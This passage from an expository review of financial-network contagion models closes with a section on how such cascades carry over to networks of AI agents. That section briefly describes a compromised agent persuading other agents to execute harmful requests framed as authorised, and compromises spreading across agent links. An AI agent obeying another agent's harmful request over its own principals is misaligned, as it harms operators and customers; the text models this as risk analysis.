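| 20% | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |
| 50% | 1 to 3 | 8 or more |
| 80% | 1 or 2 | 12 or more |
| 95% | none | all |

The proposition doesn't determine what happens in the cases in between, such as when four to seven other firms together own 50% of each firm. When other firms own only 5% of each firm, firms depend too little on one another for failure to spread. When they own 95%, each firm holds something close to a share of the whole economy, so losing its own asset has little effect on it.

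In simulations of 100 firms with c at 50% and the same 7% margin, fewer than 20% of firms failed when firms had three or fewer owners on average. Cascades were large when the average was roughly 5 to 15 owners and smaller above that. The dangerous range is higher than in the table, probably because the number of owners varied from firm to firm and because failure destroyed value on top of the lost asset. Increasing c from 10% to 50% made cascades larger. First failures became rarer only at much higher levels of integration.

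The same pattern appeared in a network with ten large core firms, all linked to one another, and 90 small firms, each linked to one core firm. When a small firm failed first and the core firms owned little of one another, at most one core firm failed with it. When the core firms owned intermediate shares of one another, the failure spread widely. When they owned large shares, they depended so little on any one small firm that they withstood its failure.

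Elliott and colleagues also prove that, in a network of any shape, trading shares or assets at fair prices does not save any firm that would have failed in a cascade, provided the trades leave every firm at least as dependent on every other as before. This result applies to cascades at given asset prices, so it does not conflict with the finding that high integration can prevent a first failure.

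In this model, as in Gai and Kapadia's, diversifying by adding links is harmful only while the network is still becoming connected, and eventually it stops contagion. But this protection is against the failure of a single asset. In further simulations, Elliott and colleagues cut one firm's assets by 5% to 20% and gave every other firm some chance of suffering the same cut. Even when this chance was low, relatively small shocks often led to very many failures, and the number was hard to predict.

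Firms that depend on one another also have a reason to prevent each other's failure. Suppose the two firms in the first example have assets of 10 each. Firm 2 fails if it is worth less than 11, and failure would cost it 6. If firm 1 does nothing, the firms end up worth 8 and 6. If firm 1 transfers 1 to firm 2, firm 2 survives and the firms are worth 9 and 11, so even firm 1, which paid for the rescue, is better off.

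But firm 2 can exploit this. When Elliott and colleagues let it choose from a range of failure costs and thresholds, its best choice was a failure cost of 10 and a survival threshold of 13. Firm 1 would lose 3.3 if firm 2 failed, so it pays the 3 needed to prevent the failure, and firm 2 ends up worth 13 instead of 10. This incentive grows stronger as a firm bears less of its own failure cost. Integration can therefore encourage both rescues and the high failure costs that make cascades dangerous.

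### When partners penalise a weakened bank

*Liaisons dangereuses* (Battiston, Delli Gatti and colleagues, 2012) is less favourable to diversification. In its model, risk falls as a bank adds partners but rises again beyond a certain number. Losses grow before any bank defaults, because partners that see a bank weaken offer it worse terms, which weakens it further.

Battiston and colleagues track each bank's capital as a share of its assets, on a scale where 1 is the maximum and 0 means default. Random shocks move this ratio up or down, typically by σ per quarter. A bank with k partners spreads a fixed total exposure equally over them. If the shocks are independent, gains and losses partly cancel out, and the typical movement shrinks to σ/√k.

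Every quarter, the bank's partners check whether it has lost more than normal. If it has, they raise its interest rate, demand more collateral or stop renewing its loans, which costs the bank a further α. The threshold is εσ/√k, where σ/√k is the size of the bank's usual movements when it has k partners, and ε measures how much the partners tolerate. Because the threshold scales with those movements, the chance that an ordinary shock triggers a first penalty is the same for any number of partners. It is about 16% when ε is 1.

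What changes with k is the chance of a second penalty. The first one lowers the bank's capital by α, and the partners see this drop at the next check. If α is small compared with σ/√k, it makes little difference. If it is large, the penalty itself looks like an abnormal loss and triggers another penalty, unless a lucky shock offsets it. Diversification makes bad shocks smaller, but it does the same to the good shocks that could end the spiral. In the long run, the share of quarters with a penalty is

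q = Φ(−ε) / [1 − Φ(α√k/σ − ε) + Φ(−ε)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The table uses Battiston and colleagues' formulas and the values from one of their examples, σ = 0.25, α = 0.055 and ε = 1. The last column assumes that the penalty shrinks to α/√k, in line with the bank's normal movements.

| Partners | Quarters with a penalty (fixed penalty) | Default probability per quarter (fixed penalty) | Default probability per quarter (shrinking penalty) |
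| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 19% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 22% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 35% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 58% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 90% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

When the penalty is fixed, a bank is least likely to default with about 15 partners. A bank with 200 partners is under penalty almost all the time and is more than three times as likely to default.

The result depends on the penalty staying large while normal movements in the bank's capital shrink. Battiston and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the assumption by pointing out that a lender may raise its interest rate or collateral requirement by a fixed amount. That is plausible for a moderate number of partners, but with 200, the bank's capital normally moves by about 0.018 in a quarter, so partners would be responding to a loss of that size with a penalty three times as large. They would also have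 to keep mistaking the effects of their own penalties for new bad news. A defender of diversification can reasonably expect lenders to respond less harshly to smaller losses, and if the response shrinks as fast as the losses do, the upturn in risk disappears.

Battiston and colleagues then add cascades. As banks share more of their risks, their capital levels move more closely together, so when one bank's capital reaches zero, others are likely to be near zero too. Each default costs a lender 1/k of its portfolio. In the resulting cascades, either less than 5% or more than 90% of banks default, and the probability of a large cascade again falls and then rises with the number of partners. For a given average level of capital, though, having enough partners still prevents a cascade. The harm in this model comes from the penalties, which drain capital from the whole system until even a well-diversified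 network can't absorb a default.

As an illustration, Battiston and colleagues fitted the model to the share prices of 36 large institutions that received emergency support from the US Federal Reserve. When they assumed 9, 25 or about 56 links per institution, the best number was roughly 4, 11 or 24 respectively, which suggested that the system was over-diversified. This evidence is weak because they used only the period from August 2007 to March 2009, when markets were falling, and took the average decline as the effect of the penalties, although bad news about mortgages would also have caused a decline.

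### Write-downs before default

Caccioli asks whether lending networks matter, since models calibrated to real data usually produce little contagion. They may produce so little because most of them count losses only at default and leave out the earlier write-downs that Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson include. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2016), in *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*, cite an estimate that such write-downs accounted for two thirds of the losses from borrowers' credit problems, and defaults for one third.

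Each entry in the leverage matrix is the size of a loan divided by the lender's capital buffer. If bank i has lent bank j 1.5 times i's buffer, the entry for i and j is 1.5. A bank's interbank leverage is the sum of the entries for its loans, or its total interbank lending divided by its buffer. In the simplest version of the model, when a borrower loses 10% of its buffer, its lenders write down their loans to it by 10%. These write-downs reduce the lenders' own buffers, so the banks that lent to them write down loans in turn.

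The largest eigenvalue of the leverage matrix is the factor by which losses eventually grow or shrink each round. A small shock fades if this factor is below 1, but if it is above 1, losses keep growing until banks default.

For two banks that have lent to each other, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of the product of their leverages. Suppose A has lent B 1.5 times A's buffer, and B has lent A half of B's buffer. Their leverages are 1.5 and 0.5, so the product is 0.75 and the eigenvalue is 0.87. If A loses 10% of its buffer, B loses 5%, and A then loses another 7.5%. The losses shrink with each round and add up to 40% of A's buffer and 20% of B's. If B's leverage is 0.8 instead, the product is 1.2 and the eigenvalue is 1.10. A's first loss of 10% then leads to further losses of 12% and 14.4%, and they keep growing until A fails and B has lost 80% of its buffer.

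With a third bank, C, we can add links without changing how much any bank lends. A's leverage is 1.5 and B's is 2, while C borrows but doesn't lend. Each lender splits its lending equally among its borrowers. The last column shows the effect of C losing 10% of its buffer.

| Loans | Largest eigenvalue | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lends to B, B lends to C | 0 | A loses 30% of its buffer, B 20% |
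| B also lends to A | 1.22 | A and B fail |
| A also lends to C | 0.87 | A loses 60%, B 70% |

In the first network, a loss travels from C to B to A and stops, because nobody has lent to A. The second network has a loop, so losses at A return to B. The last loan creates no new loop and reduces lending within the existing one, which makes the system stable again. Bardoscia and colleagues find the same switching between stability and instability in a larger example. An eigenvalue below 1 means that losses eventually stop growing, but the table shows that they can still be larger than in a network with fewer links.

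### Instability at a density of 3%

Bardoscia and colleagues applied this test to the 2013 balance sheets of the 50 largest listed banks in the European Union. They didn't know who had lent to whom, so they started with random networks without loops and added loans one at a time until every bank lent to every other. After each step, they resized the loans to keep each bank's total interbank lending and borrowing the same. In 100 repetitions, some networks became unstable at a density of only 3%, or about 1.5 borrowers per bank. Several switched between stable and unstable before staying above the threshold.

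Adding banks can have a similar effect. In a large random network, the largest eigenvalue approaches the banks' average leverage. A small network with average leverage above 1 can be stable by chance, but it will become unstable if it grows large enough, even if average leverage and the number of loans per bank stay the same.

Limits on single loans don't rule out losses that grow as they spread. Suppose two loops of three banks share one bank, and every loan equals 80% of the lender's buffer. A loss that travels around one loop shrinks to about 51% of its size, but a loss at the shared bank travels around both loops and returns as about 102%. The system is unstable even though no loan exceeds its lender's buffer and the average leverage is only 0.96. Even a limit of 15% of the buffer would not be enough if eight banks each lent that much to every other bank, because each would have a leverage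 of 1.05.

Total exposure is fixed in the European experiment, so larger balance sheets can't explain the result. Defenders of diversification still have several good answers.

The starting point matters because a network without loops always has an eigenvalue of 0, so added links can only raise it at first. When every bank lends to every other roughly in proportion to how much each borrows, the eigenvalue is close to the banks' average leverage, weighted toward large borrowers. That average was above 1 for these banks. If it had been below 1, the same experiment would have ended in a stable system.

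If all banks have the same leverage, the eigenvalue equals that leverage at any density, so adding links does not affect stability. If every bank's leverage is below 1, no pattern of loans can make the system unstable. A bank with interbank loans of 5% of assets and a buffer of 7% has a leverage of about 0.7, while the banks in the benchmark of Nier and colleagues have a leverage of 4. Among European banks between 2008 and 2013, leverage ranged from almost zero to more than 2.5 for the top 5%. Regulators concerned about this mechanism could therefore ask banks to hold more capital against interbank loans rather than to have fewer partners.

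Recovery after default also lowers the eigenvalue. The figures above assume that lenders recover nothing. If they expect to recover a fraction ρ of every loan, every entry of the matrix is multiplied by 1 − ρ. The unstable three-bank network becomes stable once lenders expect to recover more than about 18% of each loan.

Finally, a bank that loses a tenth of its buffer may not become 10 percentage points more likely to default. Bardoscia and colleagues themselves consider it more realistic that small losses barely raise the risk, which then climbs steeply as the bank nears default. Under such a rule, an eigenvalue above 1 makes instability possible but not certain. Instability is guaranteed only if the eigenvalue is still above 1 after it is multiplied by the rate at which the first small losses raise the probability of default. If losing 10% of the buffer adds only 1 percentage point, that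 rate is 0.1, so the eigenvalue has to exceed 10.

Banks can amplify each other's losses even if they don't lend to each other. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) studied banks that own the same assets, so that one bank's sales lower the value of what the others hold. It too found a critical level of leverage below which the system was always stable. Above that level, too much diversification made contagion worse because it gave banks more assets in common.

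## How likely large shocks are, and who chooses the links

In the ten-bank example, a shock of 5.5 causes one default in the complete network and a shock of 11 causes ten, while two separate groups of five lose five banks in either case. Which is safer overall depends on how often each size of shock occurs. If a share q of all shocks are large and the rest are 5.5, the expected number of defaults per shock is

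complete network: 1 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 1 + 9q

two groups: 5

The two averages are equal at q = 4/9, so splitting the network reduces the average number of defaults only if more than about 44% of shocks are large.

This calculation treats ten defaults as ten times as bad as one. Harm may grow faster than that, because healthy banks can take over a failed bank's customers, and after ten defaults no healthy bank is left. If harm grows with the square of the number of defaults, the complete network scores 1 + 99q and the two groups score 25, so they break even at about q = 0.24.

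Both figures assume that the smaller shocks lie between 5 and 10. Below 5, the groups also lose only one bank. Suppose a share m of shocks falls between 5 and 10, a share q is above 10, and the rest are below 5. The groups then have 1 + 4(m + q) expected defaults, and they do better than the complete network when q is more than 0.8m. If 90% of shocks are below 5, the groups do better once large shocks exceed about 4.4% of the total. The groups can therefore do better even when large shocks are rare, as long as medium shocks, which only the complete network absorbs, are also rare.

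### The best group size when shocks vary widely

Cabrales, Gottardi and Vega-Redondo (2017), in *Risk-sharing and contagion in networks*, look for the network with the fewest expected defaults when shocks vary in size. In their model, firms swap claims on one another's projects instead of lending. A firm fails when its share of a loss exceeds its buffer, but its failure does not harm the others further. Losses therefore spread through shared assets rather than through default contagion, although the trade-off is similar.

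Only one project suffers a shock at a time, and most shocks are small. A firm on its own would fail after even a small shock, but a firm that shares with one partner would survive it. A group should therefore have at least two firms, and the question is how many more it should have, given the occasional big shock.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Cabrales and colleagues choose numbers that make this easy to follow. Each firm has a buffer of 1, keeps half of its own project and divides the other half equally among K partners. A big shock of size L costs each partner L/(2K), so all K partners fail if L is above 2K. Cabrales and colleagues assume that the chance of a big shock exceeding L is 1/L^γ (a Pareto distribution), where a lower γ makes extreme shocks more likely. The expected number of partners that fail is then

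K × 1/(2K)^γ

If γ is above 1, this number falls as K grows, so a single group of all the firms is best. If γ is below 1, it rises, so pairs are best. The table gives the results for ten firms. In the last column, 95% of big shocks come from the distribution with γ = 2 and 5% from the one with γ = 0.5.

| Size of each group | Extreme shocks rare (γ = 2) | Extreme shocks common (γ = 0.5) | Mixture |
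| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.41 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 2.12 | 0.132 |

Going from one partner to nine puts nine times as many firms at risk. When γ is 2, it cuts each partner's chance of failing from 25% to 0.3%, which more than offsets the larger number of partners. When γ is 0.5, the chance falls only from 71% to 24%, which is too little to offset it.

A γ below 1 is a strong assumption because it makes the average big shock infinitely large. Cabrales and colleagues point out that their results also hold if losses are capped, as long as the cap is high enough for one shock to bring down every firm in a single group. Their 2017 version extends the result beyond this family of distributions. One large group is best if a firm's risk of failing rises more than proportionally with its exposure to another firm, and pairs are best if it rises less than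 proportionally.

With the mixture, two groups of five have the fewest expected failures, but a single group of ten is only very slightly worse. Pairs have about twice as many expected failures as either. In this example, avoiding very small groups matters much more than finding the exact optimum.

Another compromise, besides separate groups, is for each firm to link to all the others unequally. Cabrales and colleagues find that firms should do this if one particular, very large shock is likely enough. Each firm takes large exposures to some firms and keeps its exposures to the rest just small enough for it to survive that shock. These small exposures resemble the weak ties between groups that Acemoglu and colleagues found to be safe.

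Firms that face different risks should also be in different groups. A firm whose shocks follow the γ = 2 distribution benefits from many partners, while a firm with γ = 0.5 should have only one partner, so a group containing both is the wrong size for at least one of them. Cabrales and colleagues see this as a possible new argument for separating commercial from investment banking, as US law did from 1933 to 1999.

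Cabrales and colleagues also criticise regulators' stress tests, which typically simulate a large shock to the existing network. Testing the ten banks with a shock of 11 would make the two groups look better even if such shocks were only 1% of the total, because the test leaves out the more frequent failures that links prevent. The researchers accept that such tests would be more valuable if harm grew faster than the number of defaults.

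### A limit on contagion that holds for any network

Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, question whether default contagion is likely enough to matter much. They derive a limit on it that requires no information about who has lent to whom. For each bank i, they use three quantities:

- w(i), its capital buffer;
- λ(i), its outside assets divided by its buffer;
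- β(i), the share of its debts that it owes to other banks.

Suppose only bank i suffers a shock, and it loses at most all of its outside assets. Its default cannot bring down every bank in a set D if

the sum of w(j) over all banks j in D > w(i) × β(i) × (λ(i) − 1)

The right-hand side equals β(i) times the difference between the bank's outside assets and its buffer. After the largest possible shock, the bank's own buffer absorbs part of the loss, and at least a fraction 1 − β(i) of the rest falls on depositors and other outsiders. For all the banks in D to fail, the remaining loss must use up all their buffers. If their buffers total more than that loss, at least one of them survives, however the loans are arranged, though a smaller set of banks may still fail.

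Glasserman and Young estimated these quantities for 50 large European banks from 2011 stress-test data. The average of β(i) × (λ(i) − 1) was 3.2, so a typical bank's default can't bring down a set of banks with more than 3.2 times its capital, which means at most three banks of its size. A bank ten times as large, with the same β and λ, could bring down up to 32 typical banks. The danger is greatest from large banks that have little capital relative to their assets and owe much of their debt to other banks.

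In the ten-bank example, each bank has a buffer of 1 and outside assets of 12, and it owes other banks 20 of its total debts of 31. The right-hand side is therefore about 7.1, while the other nine banks' buffers total 9. By this test, one bank's default can't bring down all the others, yet the shock of 11 did so in the complete network. The results again differ because of the order of payment, since Glasserman and Young rank all creditors equally. If outside creditors were paid first, the right-hand side would rise to 11.

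The sceptical view limits the size of the shock, since a bank can't lose more than its outside assets. The single-shock results of Acemoglu and colleagues have essentially the same limit, so it doesn't explain why the two models give different results here. Glasserman and Young also criticise the seniority assumption. Banks and outsiders both hold bank debt and deposits, so a payment order based on the type of lender is hard to justify.

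Even where contagion is possible, a set of banks may be more likely to fail from their own losses than from contagion. In one of Glasserman and Young's examples, a bank at the center of the network has a buffer of 10 and outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four other banks, which each have a buffer of 5 and outside assets of 50. The bank at the center must lose more than 80 to bring down the other four. If each bank loses a random fraction of its outside assets, with all fractions equally likely, the chance of such a loss is 47%. The chance that all five banks fail from independent losses of their own is 61%. Banks normally face far smaller shocks than these, but independent failures are still more likely than contagion when smaller losses are more likely than larger ones.

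Glasserman and Young prove that, for many standard shock distributions, contagion from one bank to any set of others is never more likely than such independent failures when all banks have equal outside assets, whatever the network. The result does not hold for independent shocks with Pareto-like tails, because one very large shock can then be more likely than several moderate ones. The sceptical result therefore depends on the thickness of the tail, as does the best group size.

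Glasserman and Young also compare expected losses with those in a system without interbank links. If each bank has at most a 1% chance of losing its whole buffer directly, links add no more than 1.75% to expected losses with the European figures. Bankruptcy costs equal to half of each shortfall raise this limit to 4.2%. They note that their results agree with empirical studies and simulations, which have found it difficult to generate contagion through interbank losses alone. However, both limits apply to averages over all shocks, so they could hold even if links did great damage on rare occasions.

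### Shocks that reach many banks at once

The test for a single shock assumes that all the other banks still have their full buffers. Suppose instead that a fall in bond prices first costs every bank half of its capital. A bank's outside assets and its buffer fall by the same amount, so the right-hand side of the condition doesn't change, but the buffers on the left are halved. A typical European bank could then bring down up to six others of its size, instead of at most three.

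Two shocks can also together exceed a threshold that neither would reach alone, as in the ten-bank example. Acemoglu and colleagues simulated 20 banks with buffers of 1, each with an independent 5% chance of a shock. With shocks of 15, their payment rule implies about 5.7 expected defaults in the complete network and 8.0 in two separate groups of ten. But in the complete network, 5.3 of the 5.7 come from the 26% of cases in which two or more banks suffer shocks and all 20 fail.

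Li and Yang (2026), in *Held-to-Maturity Accounting*, show how an accounting rule can cause banks to report losses together. US banks may record bonds at cost if they intend to hold them until they mature. When interest rates rise, these bonds lose market value, but the loss does not appear in the bank's reported capital unless the bank has to sell. Withdrawals forced Silicon Valley Bank to recognise large losses of this kind. If many banks own similar bonds and face withdrawals at the same time, losses that built up over years can reduce their reported capital all at once.

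Li and Yang simulated banks that form their own lending links and hold assets whose returns move together. When they raised the correlation between returns from 0.8 to 0.9, the average number of defaults rose from about 12 to over 58. They also tested the same total loss spread over different numbers of shocks. One large shock caused an average of 12.03 defaults, two smaller shocks caused 1.68, and three caused 0.08. Between the smaller shocks, banks had time to reduce their borrowing and adjust their loans. These averages don't separate the defaults caused by links from those that bond losses would have caused anyway.

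That distinction is central to Glasserman and Young's reply. Common shocks make it more likely that many banks fail directly, so contagion explains a smaller share of failures. If all 20 banks in the simulation always suffered their shocks together, they would all fail 5% of the time in any network. Common shocks therefore weaken the claim that one bank can bring down only a few others, but they don't show that contagion causes most failures in a crisis. Links matter most when a common loss has weakened many banks without bringing them down.

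### Why banks may choose a dangerous network

Banks choose their own borrowers and lenders, so no one can pick the safest of the networks compared so far. Acemoglu and colleagues studied these choices in the 2013 working paper version of their model. In that version, each lender sets an interest rate that depends on whom its borrower lends to, so a bank that takes risks has to compensate its direct lenders for the risk to them.

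This is enough in a chain of three banks, where bank 3 lends to bank 2, which may lend to bank 1. If the loan to bank 1 would endanger bank 3 too much, bank 3 can offer bank 2 a lower rate to hold cash instead. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the banks form this chain exactly when it is best for them as a group.

In a longer chain, nobody charges a bank for the harm it does to its lender's lenders. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a network externality, meaning a cost to banks that are not party to the loan. In a ring, banks may therefore lend to one another even when the expected damage from contagion means they would be better off holding cash.

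The same externality can prevent banks from spreading their loans. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two separate rings with a network in which each bank splits its lending equally between two borrowers, one in each former ring. With the numbers from the ten-bank example, a shock of 4.5 brings down four banks in a ring of five. If all the banks split their lending, the same shock brings down only the hit bank and its two lenders, because each lender passes on a loss too small to bring down anyone else.

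A bank that splits its lending between the two rings raises its own risk of failure if no other bank does the same. In the separate rings, it fails after four of the ten possible shocks: one to itself and one to each of the three banks before it in the chain. If it alone splits its lending, it fails after five, because losses can now reach it from either ring and half of a large loss is still enough to make it fail. Each bank's risk falls to three in ten only if all of them split their lending.

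Banks can also form too many links. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a complete network in which a share p of shocks is large enough to bring down every bank. If one of ten banks holds cash instead of lending, its own chance of default falls by 0.9p. The expected number of defaults across all ten falls by 1.8p, because the other nine are also safe when the large shock hits this bank. The bank gets only half of this benefit, and if large shocks are rare, the interest from lending outweighs its half. Banks that each choose sensibly can therefore form a robust-yet-fragile network.

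The externality depends on harm to distant banks, but Cabrales and colleagues find a conflict that arises even without such harm. In the example with mixed shocks, each firm would most like to be in a group of seven. If seven of the ten firms form one, the other three are left in a group that is too small. The expected number of failures among partners is then about 0.139, compared with 0.130 for two groups of five. The conflict disappears when one large group or pairs are best, because every firm can then have the group size it wants.

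*Endogenous Financial Networks* (Hazell and Elliott, 2016) describes a conflict between a bank's owners and its creditors. Networks that are best for society move value from the owners of healthy banks to the creditors of failing ones, so owners profit from trades that take their banks out of such networks. They gain most from trades that make their bank and its partners fail at the same time. A likely reason is that owners have nothing more to lose from a partner's default once their own bank has failed.

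### What limits on single exposures do

These conflicts give regulators a reason to restrict banks' choices, for example by capping loans to a single borrower. In the two rings above, each bank lends 20 to one borrower. A cap of 10 would make all the banks split their lending, which none of them would do alone, and would cut each bank's risk of default from four in ten to three in ten.

When shocks are larger, the effect of a cap on loan size depends on how banks comply. Suppose the ten banks are in two groups of five, each loan is 5, and a regulator caps each loan at 4.

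| Response to the cap | Total lending per bank | Defaults after a shock of 5.5 | Defaults after a shock of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Spread the same lending over all nine other banks | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Keep the same four borrowers and lend less | 16 | 5 | 5 |

If banks respond to the cap by spreading their loans, the groups become a complete network, and whether the cap helps depends on the same break-even shares of 44% and 24%. If they keep their partners and lend less, this cap makes no difference, because each lender still loses 1.125 after the smaller shock, more than its buffer of 1. A cap can also rule out the safest network. When extreme shocks are common, Cabrales and colleagues recommend pairs, which require each firm to have a very large exposure to its partner.

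A cap below the lender's buffer works better. If no bank may lend more than 0.9 to any other, one default can't bring down a lender, however large the shock. But a bank with nine borrowers can then lend at most 8.1 in total instead of 20. The cap also fails if two borrowers default together, because the lender then loses 1.8. A cap of 0.3 would let a bank survive three defaults but not four, and would limit its total lending to 2.7.

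Regulators also have to know how large the buffer really is. If a bank reports a buffer of 1 but has hidden bond losses of 0.5, a loan of 0.9 complies with the cap, but losing it would still bring the bank down.

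## Which parts of the bank models carry over to AI agents

Most parts of the bank model have a rough counterpart in networks of AI agents, where one agent's failure can cause others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer with separate agents for forecasting demand, ordering materials, scheduling the factory and booking trucks. Such agents may also buy data from other firms' agents, run tools that outsiders maintain, and pay or be paid for work. A regulator can cap a loan because every loan has a stated size, but much of what passes between agents has no such number.

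| Bank model | Counterpart among agents | Where the match breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | A failed or wrong output | A lender notices a missed payment, but a wrong output can go unnoticed |
| Interbank exposure | Reliance on another agent's output | A lender can lose no more than the loan, but a wrong output can cost far more than its price |
| Capital buffer | Checking, spare capacity and fallback suppliers | Capital covers any money loss, while each of these covers only some failures |
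| Senior creditors | The people who bear the final loss | Depositors lose money last, but harm from an agent can reach people first |

Capital is the hardest part of the bank models to match in AI agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers, argues that agents have no equivalent to it. Capital is in the same unit as the losses it covers, a dollar of it offsets a dollar of loss from any source, and later income can make up for lost money. An agent's mistakes may leak data, break a law and lose money all at once. Spare capacity for reviewing the agent's actions does not make them reversible, and leaked data cannot be taken back.

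Checking also has diminishing returns. Nagaraj and Lee simulated customer-service agents and measured the loss that only 1% of sessions exceeded. The first units of review capacity cut this loss by about $4,056 each, and the last units by about $589 each. Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters for illustration, so only the pattern matters.

Checking has one advantage over capital, which shrinks with each loss a bank absorbs. A check can keep catching wrong outputs, at least until there is too much work to review. Fallback suppliers help mainly with visible failures, such as missing data, because an agent that receives plausible but wrong data has no reason to switch.

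In the bank models, senior creditors such as depositors limit contagion because any part of a loss that falls on them goes no further. Customers who bear the final loss from an AI agent's wrong output don't protect the rest of the network in this way, because the copies that other agents hold remain just as wrong.

### Divided losses and copied errors

The main difference is that a bank's shortfall is divided among its lenders, while an agent's error reaches every recipient in full. In the complete ten-bank network, if the hit bank is 4.5 short, each of its nine lenders loses 0.5. If an agent sends a wrong figure to nine others, adding a tenth recipient puts one more agent at risk without reducing the error the first nine receive.

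Reid and colleagues show how this might happen at the manufacturer. The forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the scheduling agent moves workers off other products, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. Each of these three agents acts on the full wrong number and adds its own costs, rather than taking a share of the extra 94,500 units.

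So the effect that protects dense lending networks against small shocks, the splitting of a loss, is missing here. The closest financial model is the infection model of Blume and colleagues, in which every link keeps its full strength however many links there are. Nagaraj and Lee use the same idea for agents. Each agent has c links on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q, so what matters is

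β = c × q

If β is below 1, an outbreak reaches only a handful of agents, however large the population. If β is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share S of the population. The equation for S is the one for the probability of a wide cascade among banks, with β in place of R. But R eventually falls as banks add links, while β keeps rising as agents add links unless something reduces q. With q at 0.2, an outbreak stays small at four links per agent, but can reach 31% of the population at six links and 80% at ten.

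The chance that a random first failure starts such an outbreak is also S. Extra links therefore make outbreaks more likely and larger, whereas they could make cascades among banks rarer.

Dividing the agents into isolated segments still limits the damage. With β at 2, an outbreak that starts at a single point reaches at most 80% of all agents without segments, and at most 20% with four equal segments. As with the separate groups of banks, this protection weakens when trouble starts in several segments at once, which an attacker can arrange. Using different models in different agents can also lower q, because an attack written for one model may fail against another.

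Nagaraj and Lee add a route that has no counterpart in lending. Agents that can write to one another can also persuade one another. A compromised agent might present a harmful request as authorised, and the recipient would then carry it out with its own legitimate permissions. If each agent can write to c′ others and a request succeeds with probability p, β becomes

β = c × q + c′ × p

If c × q is 0.8 for technical links and c′ × p is 0.4 for persuasion, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. The same population looks safe to someone who examines only the technical links. Isolating networks and credentials does not stop agents from being persuaded.

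Adding the two products assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the compromise by both routes. If it passes on only the persuasive message, a wide outbreak requires one of the products to exceed 1 on its own, and neither does in this population. These figures are all calculations, and Nagaraj and Lee did not estimate q or p from agents in use.

### Agent links that behave like loans

Some obligations between agents, such as payment for work, can be divided among counterparties. If an agent orders work from five others at 4 each and its operator then can't pay, each supplier loses 4. If the agent had spread the same order of 20 over ten suppliers, each would have lost 2. A supplier that delivers before it is paid is in effect a lender, and its buffer against loss is the capital of the firm that runs it. Paying in advance moves the exposure to the buyer, who may never receive the work.

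For such debts, the bank models apply almost unchanged, including their conditions on the size of debts relative to buffers. The main complication is that one firm may operate many agents. An agent that spreads its sales over ten buyers gains no protection if the same firm operates all ten, because they will default together.

A failed agent's work is also split among other agents. Suppose ten agents each handle 75 tasks an hour and can handle up to 100. When some fail, the agents linked to them share their tasks equally, and any agent with more than 100 tasks an hour fails too. The table gives the final number of failures in three networks. In the network with two groups, tasks can't move between the groups.

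| Agents that fail first | Each linked to all others | Two groups of five | Ring, with tasks passing to the next agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, or 5 if both are in one group | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 or 6 | 10 |

The same reversal occurs as for banks, with spare capacity in place of capital. After two failures, the eight remaining agents in the complete network have about 94 tasks each and can handle them. After three, the remaining seven would have about 107 each and would all fail, while one of the two groups would survive.

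But an agent can refuse extra work, while a bank cannot refuse a loss on a loan it has already made. If no agent accepts more than 100 tasks, the seven survivors complete 700 of the 750 tasks and nobody else fails. The customers whose 50 tasks go undone are much like senior creditors, because their loss stops the cascade.

*How Damage Diversification Can Reduce Systemic Risk* (2015) distinguishes exposure diversification, where a node with more neighbours depends less on each of them, from damage diversification, where a failing node with more neighbours harms each of them less. Shared workload is an example of damage diversification.

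*Correlations between thresholds and degrees* (2017) finds that giving well-connected nodes extra protection shrinks cascades under exposure diversification, but that under damage diversification it is better to protect nodes with few neighbours. The latter is probably because a failing hub spreads its load thinly, while an agent with a single neighbour passes all its work to that neighbour. An operator with spare capacity might therefore allocate it first to the agents with the fewest substitutes.

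### Majority and all-needed dependence

Links also bring information in, and an agent with several sources can compare them. Whether this helps depends on how the agent uses them. Take five independent sources, each wrong 10% of the time. An agent that follows the majority errs only when at least three are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%

An agent that needs all five to be right fails far more often:

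1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

With nine sources, the majority is wrong 0.09% of the time, while an agent that needs all nine fails 61% of the time. The increase in density makes an agent that follows the majority about ten times more reliable, but makes one that needs every source considerably less reliable.

A bank that any single default can bring down is like the agent that needs all five. The bank can change that by dividing its loans among more borrowers, but an agent usually has no equivalent option. If it needs a price, a delivery date and a signed contract, a second source for the price helps only with the price.

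Sometimes the designer can choose the rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies groups of agents that approve or reject proposals. Requiring every agent to approve stops most bad proposals but also blocks many good ones, and requiring only one approval does the reverse. In the paper's tests, choosing the number of approvals based on how harmful each kind of mistake is cut the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for the agents' tendency to err together brought the total reduction to 16%.

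### Common failure from shared models

If the five sources run on one model and always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single source. Real models fall between this case and independence. Li and Hai gave 28 language models four kinds of approve-or-reject task with known answers and collected 174,384 votes. They describe each judgement as the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and measure the size of the shared part on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated runs of the same model typically scored close to 1. Openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6.

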